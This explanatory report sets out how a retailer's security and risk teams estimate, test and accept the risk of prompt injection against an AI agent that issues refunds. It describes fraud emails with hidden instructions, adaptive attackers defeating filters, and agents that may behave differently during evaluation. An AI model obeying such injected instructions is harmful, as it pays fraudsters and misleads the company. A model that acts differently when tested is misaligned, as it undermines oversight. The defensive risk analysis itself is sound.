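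Least privilege can't stop an attacker from misusing access the agent needs. The agent has to be able to pay refunds, so some fraudulent refunds will be within its permissions, and the team needs other controls for those.

### Choosing between kinds of control

A team can limit what an agent may do or filter what it reads. Limits are more dependable because the payment tool can block a $5,000 refund whether or not the email behind it is honest, while a filter has to recognise an attack, even one worded in a new way. But limits also restrict legitimate work every day. If the retailer cut the maximum refund to $20, fraudsters would gain very little, but clerks would again have to handle most refunds for broken kettles. It makes sense to remove every permission the agent can do without, then use filters to protect the rest.

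The team also has to divide its effort between preventing attacks and detecting them. Prevention matters most when the company can't undo the harm, as with money that has left its account. Detection is more useful against repeated attacks, because noticing one fraudulent refund can prevent others. Detection is harder with agents than with people. In an example from the Five Eyes guidance, an attacker takes over a tool that a purchasing agent uses and approves payments through it. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made every payment. The retailer's analysts would do better to look for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in refunds for one product, than to examine refunds one by one.

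Human approval is the usual control for important actions. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the guidance calls for it on high-impact actions. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) went further in its advice to individuals, recommending that a person review, approve and monitor what agents do.

If a clerk at the retailer had to approve every refund, the agent would save little time, and the approvals might catch little fraud. Someone who sees hundreds of honest requests a day will probably start clicking "approve" without reading, and a fraudulent request for $60 looks like all the others. It is better to reserve human review for cases where a person can add something, which at the retailer are refunds above $200 and requests that an automatic control has flagged as suspicious.

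The retailer's security team chooses two new controls. An input filter scans each email before it reaches the agent and sends suspicious ones to a clerk. A refund check, written in ordinary program code, compares each refund the agent proposes with the order record and holds the payment if it finds a problem, such as an earlier refund for the same item. This check works alongside the $200 limit and also covers smaller refunds. Both controls pass doubtful cases to a person instead of rejecting them, so an honest customer whose email looks odd waits longer but still gets an answer.

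In the team's tests, the filter stops 80% of attacks and the refund check stops 75%.

### How far to trust a percentage

Published results on prompt injection give several reasons to be careful with figures like these. The best known is that attackers adapt to defences, as they did in *The Attacker Moves Second*. If the team measured the retailer's 80% on a fixed set of attacks, the figure may not hold against attackers who change their methods.

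The number of attempts also matters. If each attack email independently had a 20% chance of passing the filter, a fraudster who sent ten would have an 89% chance of getting at least one through.

Real attack attempts are not independent. In Anthropic's graphical-interface test of Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, attackers would have broken in by the tenth try in about 86% of cases, but they had done so in only 78.6% even after 200 tries. Some test scenarios must have failed quickly while others withstood all 200. An average hides this difference, so a team should record which attacks succeed as well as how many.

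In the same test, the safeguards had prevented a little over a quarter of the successes by the 200th try. A team can only measure what a control adds if it runs the same attacks with and without it. Otherwise, the team may credit a filter with stopping attacks that the model would have resisted anyway.

Gray Swan's results for successive versions of Claude suggest that the model sometimes matters more than the filter. A team with an old model and a limited budget should find out how much an upgrade would help before it buys anything else.

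In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) proved that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every prompt an adaptive attacker might devise. According to NIST, where Vassilev works, the proof extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

Filters are still useful, because the theorem shows that some prompt will get through but doesn't show that a fraudster will find it this year. NIST concludes that organisations should give up "one and done" security and keep monitoring and updating their guardrails. The retailer therefore needs to budget for maintaining the filter as well as buying it. The $200 limit is less vulnerable because the payment tool can enforce it without judging a prompt.

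The retailer's refund check is also ordinary code, but checking a refund claim is harder than enforcing a limit. The code can confirm that a customer bought a kettle, but not that the kettle arrived broken, so a fraudster with a genuine order may well pass the check.

### Testing the two controls

The security team tests each control while building it. The risk team later directs independent testers to check the results. Guidance from the Five Eyes agencies calls for testing and simulated attacks throughout a system's life, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

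The tests should include genuine complaints as well as attacks, because a filter that diverted every message to a clerk would stop all the attacks but make the agent pointless. The team needs to know how many genuine complaints the filter holds up, and the customer service manager will probably ask about this first.

The size of the test also matters. If a filter stops eight attacks out of ten, its true block rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%. If it stops 400 out of 500, the range narrows to roughly 76% to 83%. Both ranges apply only to attacks like those in the test.

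The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so test emails should look like the retailer's ordinary email, with the usual spelling mistakes and order numbers. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advises deploying agents incrementally. If the retailer starts with a small share of its email, the team can compare its test results with what real customers and fraudsters do.

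### What the security team hands over

After testing, the security team gives the risk team a short document on each control. In its catalogue, NIST distinguishes between a control's strength and how much confidence an organisation can have in it. In the document, the success rate describes the control's strength, and most of the other entries help the risk team decide how much to trust that rate.

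| | Input filter | Refund check |
|---|---|---|
| What it is meant to stop | Emails that contain hidden instructions to the agent | Refunds that the order record does not support |
| Measured success rate | 80% of attacks | 75% of attacks |
| Test conditions | Refund check switched off; English-language emails; the model version in use at the time | Filter switched off; same emails and model version |
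| Known gaps | Other languages and attachments, which the team did not test | Fraudsters with a genuine order; harm that involves no refund, such as false safety advice |
| Owner | A named engineer in the security team | A named engineer in the payments group |
| What would make it fail | Attackers change their wording; the filter's supplier changes the product | Order records are late or wrong; the company changes its refund rules |

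The team tested each control separately, so the two percentages don't show how many attacks would get past both, and the risk team has to work that out.

The owner in the table is the person who keeps the control working, but the customer service manager still owns the refund risk. A named engineer is better than a department because someone has to notice when one of the events in the last row happens. For example, if the company decides to refund items without checking delivery, the payments engineer should know that the 75% figure no longer holds.

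Security teams may be reluctant to fill in the row on known gaps because it looks like a list of their own failings. But the risk team can only allow for weaknesses it knows about, so it should be more concerned by an empty row than a full one.

### Common errors

Copying a checklist is probably the easiest mistake to make, because the result looks thorough. NIST's overlay is written for organisations that already have the moderate baseline. A small company that adopted only the overlay would have guidance on AI but might have no reliable way to remove a former employee's access. Copying can also waste effort, since much of the January outline concerns training data and pipelines, which the retailer doesn't have.

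Another error is to test only against old attacks. The outline suggests measuring a model's resilience to "known attack types" before deployment. That is a sensible minimum, since a filter that misses old attacks isn't ready to launch, but it is weak evidence of how the filter will handle new ones. Teams make the problem worse when they adjust a filter until it catches every email in the test set and then report its score on those same emails. They should hold some attacks back from tuning and ask people who did not build the filter to write new ones.

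Some teams review an agent's permissions carefully at launch and never again. The Five Eyes guidance gives the example of a purchasing agent. The organisation grants it broad access to avoid friction and checks its permissions only once. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output, and by the time of an attack it has far more influence than anyone approved.

Teams can also forget to decide what happens when a control breaks. If the retailer's refund check can't reach the order database, it can hold every refund or let every refund through. Engineers under pressure to keep customers happy may choose the second option without telling anyone, and a fraudster who writes in during an outage would face no refund check.

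## How the risk team assesses what risk remains

The retailer's risk team starts with two figures from the security team. In separate tests, the input filter stopped 80% of attacks and the refund check stopped 75%. To work out how much money fraudsters will take, the risk team also has to estimate how many attacks will arrive, how often they would succeed and how much each success would cost. It can then compare the expected loss with the board's risk appetite.

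### Writing the loss scenario

A risk estimate has to be about a particular event. "Prompt injection" is too broad to estimate, because the same technique might produce a $60 refund or a false message about a recalled heater. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), the standard for a method of quantifying security risk, defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". An analyst can estimate that frequency and magnitude only after stating who acts, how, and what they harm.

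The retailer's scenario reads: "During the next year, outside fraudsters email hidden instructions to the agent and obtain refunds that the company does not owe them." This leaves out customers who lie about a broken kettle, a type of fraud that existed long before the agent. It also leaves out false safety advice and the rejection of honest claims.

Those risks get their own entries in the register, even if nobody can quantify them yet. Barrett and colleagues similarly advise AI developers to keep tracking important risks that they can't yet measure.

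### From attempts to dollars

The risk team expects 5,000 attempts a year. With both new controls switched off, 20% of attempts succeed, and the average fraudulent refund is $150. The inherent risk is therefore:

5,000 × 20% × $150 = $150,000 a year

That is a thousand successful frauds. The 20% here is the share of attacks that work on the unprotected agent. The filter also misses 20% of attacks, but that is a coincidence.

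Strictly speaking, the risk team should also exclude the $200 refund limit when it estimates inherent risk. But the retailer has never run an agent without a limit and has no data on how much it would lose if it did, so the team treats the limit as part of the agent's design.

The average refund is the most reliable of the three inputs, because it can't exceed $200. The success rate comes from tests on one version of the model. The number of attempts is the least reliable, since the company can only count the attacks it recognises. In *Modelling cyber risk*, the trade publication Risk.net reports that bank risk managers also find cyber attacks among the hardest losses to model, partly because some kinds happen daily and others very rarely.

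### Two controls that miss the same attacks

The filter misses 20% of attacks and the refund check misses 25%. If the controls fail independently, 5% of attacks (20% × 25%) get past both, and the expected loss falls to $7,500.

The two controls are independent if an attack that has passed the filter is no more likely than any other to pass the refund check. There is good reason to doubt that they are, because attackers who work to get past one control will often work to get past the other. For example, a careful fraudster writes an email that looks like an ordinary complaint, and also buys a kettle first so that the order record supports the claim.

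The risk team therefore has independent testers run attacks with both controls switched on. The testers use only attacks that fooled the unprotected agent, since attacks that failed against it would have cost nothing. The filter again stops 80%, but the refund check stops only 50% of what passes the filter. That leaves 10% of attacks and a residual risk of $15,000, twice the earlier estimate.

| | Attacks that get past the new controls | Successful frauds a year | Expected yearly loss |
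|---|---|---|---|
| Neither control | 100% | 1,000 | $150,000 |
| Both controls, if they fail independently | 5% | 50 | $7,500 |
| Both controls, according to the joint test | 10% | 100 | $15,000 |

The security team's 75% can still be correct. Of every 100 attacks, the refund check stops 75 on its own. Only 10 of those are among the 20 that the filter misses, so the other 65 are among the 80 that the filter catches. The check therefore stops 81% of the attacks that the filter catches, but only half of those it misses.

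Based on the separate tests alone, anywhere from zero to 20% of attacks could have got past both controls. The share would be zero if the two controls missed entirely different attacks, and 20% if the refund check missed everything the filter missed. The expected loss could therefore have been between nothing and $30,000. The board's appetite for refund fraud is $25,000 a year, so the risk team needed a joint test to tell whether the risk was acceptable.

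Researchers who model much larger risks often assume independence too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed catastrophic misuse of AI and loss of control over it. It finds that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection.

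Modelling every connection takes a lot of work, because five inputs form 10 pairs and ten inputs form 45. The retailer has only two new controls, so it can test the pair directly. A company with six new controls would do better to attack the whole system at once than to study all 15 pairs.

### How wrong the estimate could be

Each attempt costs the retailer $3 on average (20% × 10% × $150), so the expected loss would reach the $25,000 limit at about 8,300 attempts a year. At 5,000 attempts, it would reach the limit if 16.7% of attacks got past both controls.

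It would also reach the limit if each successful fraud cost $250 in total. The $150 covers only the refund. The FAIR standard also counts the cost of responding to an incident, such as staff time spent investigating, and "secondary" losses caused by the reactions of customers, regulators and others.

Modest errors can add up. If there were 50% more attempts than expected and 15% of attacks got through instead of 10%, the loss would be $33,750. These two errors could easily occur together, because fraudsters who find wording that works will probably send more emails.

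A small joint test would add to the uncertainty. If the testers sent 100 attacks, only 20 would reach the refund check. If the check stopped 10 of those 20, that would be consistent with a true success rate from 27% to 73%. At 27%, the expected loss would be about $22,000, just within the board's limit.

The risk team counts on a control only against the kinds of attack it has been tested on. The security team tested the filter only on emails without attachments, so the risk team assumes the filter won't stop instructions hidden in attachments. If a tenth of attacks arrived that way and the refund check stopped its usual 75% of them, the total expected loss would rise to $17,250.

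Working through these possibilities one at a time is slow, so analysts often use Monte Carlo simulation. They give each input a range, and a computer picks a value from each range at random, calculates the loss and repeats this thousands of times. Analysts can plot the resulting losses as a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance of losing more than each amount. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, recommends comparing that curve with the organisation's risk appetite. The results are only as good as the ranges people enter, and running the simulation more times doesn't make a guess about the number of attempts more accurate.

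### Rating scales

In many risk registers, managers instead rate each risk for likelihood and impact, often from 1 to 5, and place it on a coloured grid called a risk matrix. Some then multiply the two ratings to get a score.

Rating risks on a matrix is quick, and most people understand it without training. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reports that defenders often call matrices the only option because quantitative information is "scarce or nonexistent". Wall considers the theoretical basis of matrices superficial. But a risk team with hundreds of entries can't commission a joint test for each one, and a rough rating helps it decide where to look first.

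Multiplying likelihood by impact can give misleading scores. For the retailer, refund fraud is almost certain but costs little, so it might score 5 × 1 = 5. A leak of the whole customer database is very unlikely but disastrous, so it might score 1 × 5 = 5. The scores are equal even though one risk is an ordinary business cost and the other could threaten the company. The new controls also hardly change the refund score, because fraud is "almost certain" whether there are a thousand cases a year or a hundred.

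Krisper, who lists 24 problems with these methods, objects to the multiplication itself because the numbers on a rating scale are only ranks. Multiplying 3 by 2 is as meaningless as multiplying "high" by "moderate", the words those numbers stand for.

Ratings can also put risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats an example based on a US military standard, in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills 10 pounds once a week. The frequent leak rates as medium and the weekly one as high, although the frequent leak loses more fuel, at 52.5 pounds a week.

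Most of this criticism is theoretical, and experiments are fairly recent. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two online experiments on imaginary flood risks with 2,699 people. Matrices were not always better than a short paragraph. People understood them better when the labels showed how steeply the scale rose, for example 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5.

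The colours in a risk matrix can also bias decisions. According to a leaflet from the Winton Centre, a risk communication group at Cambridge, people in its studies preferred changes that moved a risk into a cell of another colour. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. A manager might therefore pay to turn a red risk amber when the same money would prevent more harm elsewhere.

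### FAIR

Analysts who use FAIR break a risk into parts they can estimate separately, and they can stop at whatever level of detail their data supports. The retailer's calculation already fits this model.

| FAIR term | Meaning | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Threat event frequency | How often someone acts in a way that could cause a loss | 5,000 attempts a year |
| Susceptibility | The chance that an attempt causes a loss | 20% × 10% = 2% |
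| Loss event frequency | How often a loss occurs | 100 frauds a year |
| Loss magnitude | The cost of each loss | $150 |

Since the answer is in dollars, a manager can compare it with the price of another control. The team can also state it as a probability, such as the standard's example of a 50% chance of losing more than $100,000 in the next 12 months.

Critics quoted by Risk.net say the results are still guesswork. The FAIR Institute replies that analysts don't have to rely on expert opinion and can use their own security logs or industry data. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* also recommends calibration where data is sparse, which usually means training estimators on questions with known answers so that they learn how wide their ranges should be.

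Jackson and colleagues point out that some FAIR-style models treat their inputs as independent or only weakly related. This mistake halved the retailer's first estimate. They add that the security frameworks they reviewed, including FAIR, were designed for human attackers whose abilities change fairly slowly.

An uninformed guess is no better in dollars than on a scale of 1 to 5. But if a forecast of 100 frauds a year turns out to be wrong, the people who made it can learn from the error, whereas almost any outcome is compatible with "likelihood 4". The retailer can reasonably use ratings to sort its register and save FAIR for risks where a decision depends on the size of the loss.

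### A rare and severe loss

The agent can also look up customer orders. The security team has restricted it to the sender's own orders, but a flaw in that restriction could let an attacker copy the whole customer database. If the risk team puts the chance of this at 0.5% a year and the cost at $10 million, the average loss is $50,000 a year.

The average annual loss of $50,000 is a poor guide, because the company loses nothing in 199 years out of 200 and $10 million in the other. A shop that loses $50,000 to shoplifters every year has the same average loss but can budget for it.

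The board therefore needs a separate limit on severe losses, such as a maximum yearly chance of losing more than $5 million. The leak would be within a limit of 1 in 100 but would exceed a limit of 1 in 1,000. The board can sensibly start from the organisation's risk bearing capacity, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes as how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals.

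Their review, from the University of Oxford, also mentions two standard measures of severe loss. Value at risk is the loss that a company should exceed only with a small, stated probability. At a probability of 1%, the leak's value at risk is zero, because a leak has only a 0.5% probability. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst 1% of years. Half of those years include a leak, so this measure comes to $5 million. A board that saw only the value at risk might conclude that it didn't need to worry about a leak.

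The average losses from refund fraud and the leak add up to $65,000 whether or not the two are connected. But if one new attack could cause both, they are more likely to happen in the same year, and the total doesn't show that.

### Whether AI risks can have probabilities

The 0.5% is much less reliable than the 20%. The risk team can measure the 20% by attacking the agent, but it can't measure the 0.5% by observation because no retailer's AI agent has been observed for 200 years. Some critics think figures like the 0.5% are meaningless or, worse, make ignorance look like knowledge.

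Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. They add that some risks, such as losing control of an AI system, have no relevant history, and that harms such as discrimination are hard to express as clear estimates. Jackson and colleagues note that insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but nobody can yet check a model of AI catastrophe against real outcomes. Without that check, nobody can show that the model is valid, and waiting for a catastrophe to test it would defeat its purpose.

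One reply is to treat experts' probabilities as degrees of belief rather than frequencies, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) does. Analysts then revise them by Bayesian methods when new evidence arrives. On this view, the 0.5% is the experts' current degree of belief, and a report of a similar leak elsewhere should raise it.

One way to assess the remaining risk is to break a large question into smaller ones. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray and colleagues trace a path from an AI system to a harm, estimate each step, and combine the estimates by simulation. They use expert judgement where data is missing and describe the field as "still in its infancy".

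*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to attackers who use AI. Its models, much like the retailer's, multiply the number of attackers by how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. The researchers first estimate these for a world with little or no AI, then estimate how AI changes them. For one scenario they ran a Delphi study, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing one another's answers. They also experimented with using language models as estimators, which is cheaper but somewhat circular, since the estimator is the same kind of system as the one being assessed.

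Researchers can test some steps of a risk model even when they can't test the whole model. Jackson and colleagues suggest randomised trials, such as ones that measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers. A good result would support one part of the risk model without showing that the rest is right.

Older industries set numerical limits on the risk of disaster. Ziosi and colleagues cite US aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. But engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor or an aircraft can fail, and nobody can yet do that for the most capable AI systems.

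The best argument for making estimates is that a manager who runs the agent without estimating the chance of a leak is still assuming it is low enough. The exact figure matters only if the decision would change within the plausible range. If the chance of a leak is between 0.1% and 2%, the average loss is between $10,000 and $200,000. If the board would pay for tighter database restrictions even at 0.1%, the two teams can stop arguing about the figure. Robust decision making, a technique from climate planning, extends this idea by testing each option against many possible futures, though Ziosi and colleagues say such techniques are largely untested for frontier AI.

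The objection is weak for the refund estimate, because the retailer can check it against its own records within months. It is stronger for the leak, where the figure is an informed opinion, and strongest for catastrophes involving the most capable models. Experts at the workshop thought many current methods may give only a lower bound on those risks, because they cover just some of the ways things could go wrong. Such an estimate can help a developer choose between two safeguards, but it is poor evidence that a model is safe.

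### Challenging the security team's figures

The risk team doesn't need to know how to build a filter. It can save effort by finding out which figures could change the decision. The average refund can't change it, because even if every fraudster took the full $200, a hundred frauds would cost $20,000, which is still below the limit. The share of attacks that get past both controls could easily change it, so the risk team should spend its time estimating that share.

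The risk team can ask who wrote the test attacks, whether they had seen the filter, and which version of the model they attacked. Reading a few of the attacks that got through is often more useful than reading a summary. If the successful emails all look like ordinary complaints from real customers, even a non-specialist can see that the two controls share a weakness.

The risk team can also check the forecast by having staff investigate a random sample of paid refunds, for example by asking the courier for proof of delivery. A hundred frauds a year is about two a week, so if the sample suggests ten a week, the forecast is too low, whichever control is failing. Counting only the frauds that someone has already noticed would make the controls look better than they are.

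Jackson and colleagues describe a similar division of labour for AI developers. Some workshop participants wanted developers to produce the basic risk models and outside evaluators to challenge or extend them with independent information. If the retailer's two teams can't agree, the risk team's figure stands, but the record should include both figures so the next reviewer knows the experts disagreed.

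### Accept, reduce, transfer or avoid

The residual risk from refund fraud is $15,000, which is below the risk appetite of $25,000, so the customer service manager can accept it. The $10,000 difference gives some protection against errors in the estimate. Ziosi and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to include a safety margin for similar reasons.

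The manager could also reduce the risk further. A control that halved the remaining fraud would save $7,500 a year, so it wouldn't be worth $20,000 a year, but a cheap improvement might still be worthwhile. Safety engineers often try to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they don't stop reducing it as soon as it becomes tolerable.

Transferring a risk usually means buying insurance, which makes little sense for frequent small frauds but may suit the data leak. Insurance would help cover the retailer's costs, but a criminal would still have customers' addresses. For this reason, Ziosi and colleagues don't count transfer as a way of mitigating safety risks. The retailer could also avoid the leak by removing the agent's access to the order database, but then the agent couldn't check orders and would be of little use.

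The leak is too large for the customer service manager to accept alone. The security team should first look for ways to tighten the agent's access, and senior management or the board should then decide what to do about the remaining risk.

### What the manager signs

The customer service manager signs the acceptance for refund fraud after the risk team confirms that the estimate is below the board's ceiling. The record can be short.

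| Entry | What the retailer records |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Outside fraudsters email hidden instructions to the agent and obtain refunds |
| Residual risk | $15,000 a year on average, from about 100 frauds |
| Limit | $25,000 a year, set by the board |
| Controls credited | The filter stops 80% of attacks; the refund check stops 50% of the rest |
| Evidence | The joint test, with its date, its size and the model version |
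| Main doubts | The number of attempts; attachments and other languages, which nobody has tested |
| Options rejected | Another control, a lower refund limit, switching off automatic refunds, with reasons |
| Accepted by | The customer service manager, by name |
| Expiry | A set date, months rather than years away |
| Triggers | A new model version, a change to the refund rules, a new kind of attack, or frauds well above two a week |

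Barrett and colleagues also recommend recording the options an organisation considered and the reasons for its choice. Without this record, a new manager can't tell whether the company rejected a lower refund limit because it would annoy customers or never thought of it.

The record needs triggers for updates because the facts behind its figures can change at any time. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe generally agreed that important new evidence should prompt an update, and that a fixed schedule alone is not enough. With only a yearly review, the retailer could rely on an old test for eleven months after its supplier replaced the model. If nothing has changed, the review may waste time.

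However, triggers only work if somebody notices them. Fraudsters could improve their emails gradually, with no single week bad enough to alarm anyone, so the acceptance also needs an expiry date. When that date comes, the agent should lose its power to issue refunds unless the manager signs again. A manager who wants to keep the service running then has to ask for current figures, and the risk team doesn't have to prove that something has gone wrong to get the risk reviewed.

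## Turning threat reports into risk estimates

When the retailer accepted the risk of refund fraud, it listed a new kind of attack as a reason to reassess that risk. The security team's analysts, who work with alerts and technical reports every day, are the most likely to notice one. The risk team needs to know how the attack changes its estimate of $15,000 a year, but the alerts and reports rarely show this.

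### What monitoring produces

| What analysts receive | Example at the retailer | What the risk team still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The filter flags an odd email | Whether it is an attack or just an odd complaint |
| Blocked attempt | The filter diverts an email, and an analyst confirms that it was an attack | How many similar emails got through |
| Vulnerability notice | The payment tool's supplier announces a flaw | Whether anyone could exploit it at the retailer |
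| Intelligence report | A security firm describes a new way to hide instructions | Whether fraudsters will try it here, and how often it would work |
| Incident record | Staff discover that the agent paid a false claim | How many false claims nobody has discovered |
| Near miss | The refund check holds a fraudulent payment that the agent had proposed | How many others the check let through |

A risk team that received every alert would soon stop reading them. But even a short, accurate report usually only describes an attack. To estimate the risk, the team also needs to know how often such attacks happen, how often they succeed and how much they cost.

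Counts of blocked attempts are especially easy to misread. If the retailer's filter got worse while the number of attacks stayed the same, it would block fewer emails, and the lower count could be mistaken for a drop in attacks.

Intelligence reports are often too general to use in a risk estimate. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) describes a letter to finance ministers from Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board. Bailey asked financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several firms. A bank could use this to plan an exercise, but the retailer can't calculate its risk from the phrase "most immediate concern".

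Incident records are more specific, if staff record the right things. *Response to Consultation*, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sent to the FSB, recommends keeping an agent's inputs and outputs, the tools it used, the permissions it exercised and any human approvals. It advises against relying on the agent's account of its reasoning, which may not match the steps the model took. If the retailer's agent pays a false claim and explains that the customer "seemed genuine", investigators still need the original email.

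### From a report to a figure

Suppose a security firm reports that a new technique for hiding instructions is spreading among refund fraudsters. A security analyst and a member of the risk team have to work out what this means for the retailer.

They start by finding the scenario it affects, which here is refund fraud by email. The same technique might also produce false safety advice, which needs a separate assessment. If a report fits no entry in the register, the company may have found a risk that nobody had written down.

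Most threat reports won't change an organisation's risk estimates. For example, a new way to steal a company's model doesn't matter to a retailer that rents one. The analyst should still write a line or two recording the report and the reason for setting it aside, so that a colleague doesn't repeat the work.

The two of them go through the inputs to the estimate for the new technique. The average fraudulent refund stays at $150 because the technique doesn't change the $200 limit. The testers measure the success rate by writing emails that use the technique and running them against both controls together. The emails still work on the unprotected agent 20% of the time. The filter now stops 40% of them, down from 80%, and the refund check still stops half of those that pass the filter.

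The number of attempts takes more care. Analysts confirm about 150 blocked attacks in a week, roughly twice the usual number. It would be natural to conclude that attempts have doubled. But if the filter catches only 40% of attacks, 150 blocked emails imply about 375 attempts a week, or roughly 20,000 a year. That is four times the original figure of 5,000. The new residual risk is:

20,000 × 20% × 60% × 50% × $150 = $180,000 a year

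| | Successful frauds a year | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate the manager accepted | 100 | $15,000 |
| If only the filter's success rate had changed | 300 | $45,000 |
| If only the number of attempts had changed | 400 | $60,000 |
| Both changes | 1,200 | $180,000 |

Either change alone would have raised the expected loss above the board's risk appetite of $25,000. Together they multiply the expected loss by twelve, although the number of blocked emails has only doubled. The company now expects to lose more with both controls in place than it previously expected to lose without either.

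They also need to say how confident they are. The figure of 20,000 assumes that one week's attacks will continue at the same rate for a year, which is a weak basis for a forecast. The filter's success rate comes from a test that may have been small. If the testers sent 50 emails and the filter stopped 20, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 26% and 55%, which would put the expected loss between $222,000 and $135,000.

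None of this uncertainty affects the conclusion. Each attempt now costs the retailer $9 on average, so about 2,800 attempts a year would reach the limit, and the retailer was getting more than that before the technique appeared.

Finally, they have to estimate how long the change will last. A loss of $180,000 a year is $15,000 a month, which is as much as the risk team had expected for the whole year. If the filter's supplier fixed the problem after one month and losses returned to normal, the total for the year would still be $28,750. The estimate also needs a review date. Without one, a temporary wave of attacks can stay in the register for years as if it were permanent, and managers learn to ignore the entry.

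### Words for likelihood and confidence

Threat reports often express likelihood in words, and readers can understand the same word very differently. In a 1964 essay, Sherman Kent of the CIA described a 1951 intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

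US intelligence agencies' analytic standards now define "unlikely" as a 20% to 45% probability, "likely" as 55% to 80%, and "very likely" as 80% to 95%.

Readers can misread probability words even when a report publishes a scale defining them. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues asked people to interpret sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel, which defined "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Readers tended to choose much lower figures, even with the definitions in front of them. They came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared beside the words in the sentence. An analyst should therefore write "likely (55% to 80%)" every time rather than rely on a key at the back.

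If the security firm writes that the technique is "likely to spread", the risk team doesn't know how far or by when. Changing "likely" to "70% likely" wouldn't tell them either. It would be more useful to write that there is a 70% chance the retailer will receive more than 200 of these emails a week by the end of March.

Confidence differs from likelihood because it describes the quality of the evidence. An analyst can say with high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The analyst might also give a 50% chance that fraudsters will start using attachments, but only because there is almost no evidence to go on, and one good report could change that estimate. Under the US standards, analysts should not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse them.

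### Shared names and formats

Analysts at different companies also need to know when they are talking about the same attack. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue gives each technique a code, such as AML.T0051 for prompt injection. If the retailer's analysts and an outside security firm both use the code, the retailer can search its records for related cases even if they call the attack by different names.

Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) is a format for exchanging threat information between computers. Its entry types include attackers, attack techniques and sightings, and entries can have an optional confidence score from 0 to 100. A security tool can read a STIX file directly, so nobody has to copy hundreds of suspicious addresses out of a PDF. Megas and colleagues suggest in their draft Cyber AI Profile that AI could speed up sharing through such formats.

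These tools are mainly for the security team. A code identifies a technique, but the risk team can't learn from it how often that technique gets past the retailer's filter. Two companies can receive the same STIX file and correctly reach opposite conclusions because one has an agent that pays refunds and the other doesn't.

### A one-page message

The security team therefore needs a different format for its reports to the risk team. One page is enough, and a fixed layout helps people find the part they need and notice when somebody has left it blank.

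| Entry | What the retailer's message contains |
|---|---|
| Main point | Expected refund fraud has risen from $15,000 to $180,000 a year, above the $25,000 limit |
| Scenario | Outside fraudsters email hidden instructions to the agent and obtain refunds |
| Evidence | A security firm's report; a test of both controls; one week of confirmed attacks |
| Attempts | About 20,000 a year, up from 5,000; low confidence |
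| Success rate | The filter stops 40%, down from 80%; the refund check still stops half of the rest; moderate confidence |
| Loss per fraud | $150, unchanged; high confidence |
| Duration | Unknown; the teams will repeat the test in two weeks |
| What would change the estimate | A fix from the filter's supplier; a larger test; a clear fall in attacks |
| Decision needed | Whether the manager's acceptance still stands |
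| Technical details | The ATLAS code and a link to the test emails |
| Authors | A named analyst and a named member of the risk team |

The main point goes first because a senior manager may read nothing else. The customer service manager can compare $180,000 with $25,000 without understanding hidden text, so the explanation of how the attack works can come later, though analysts often prefer to begin with it because it is usually the most interesting part.

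If the two teams disagree about a figure, both versions should appear, as in the acceptance record.

AI can help with the drafting. Megas and colleagues suggest using it to summarise technical risks for executives, but they also warn that attackers may try to manipulate defensive AI systems. A report on prompt injection may well quote a working example, and a model summarising the report could follow the instructions in that example. A person should check the figures in the draft against the original report.

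### What the risk team should ask for

The risk team should also give the analysts a short list of questions, because it knows which facts would change a decision. Analysts can't watch everything equally closely, and without guidance they will probably concentrate on whatever is newest or most technically impressive.

At the 5,000 attempts a year in the retailer's original estimate, the expected loss reaches the board's limit if the filter stops only two-thirds of attacks. The risk team can therefore ask the analysts to test the filter regularly and report as soon as its success rate falls close to 67%, which is much easier to act on than a request to "monitor prompt injection".

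It also helps to choose that figure in advance. In its June 2026 consultation report, the FSB generally prefers institutions to set performance thresholds for an AI system before they see the results. Otherwise, a manager who likes the agent may see a success rate of 60% and only then decide that 60% is acceptable.

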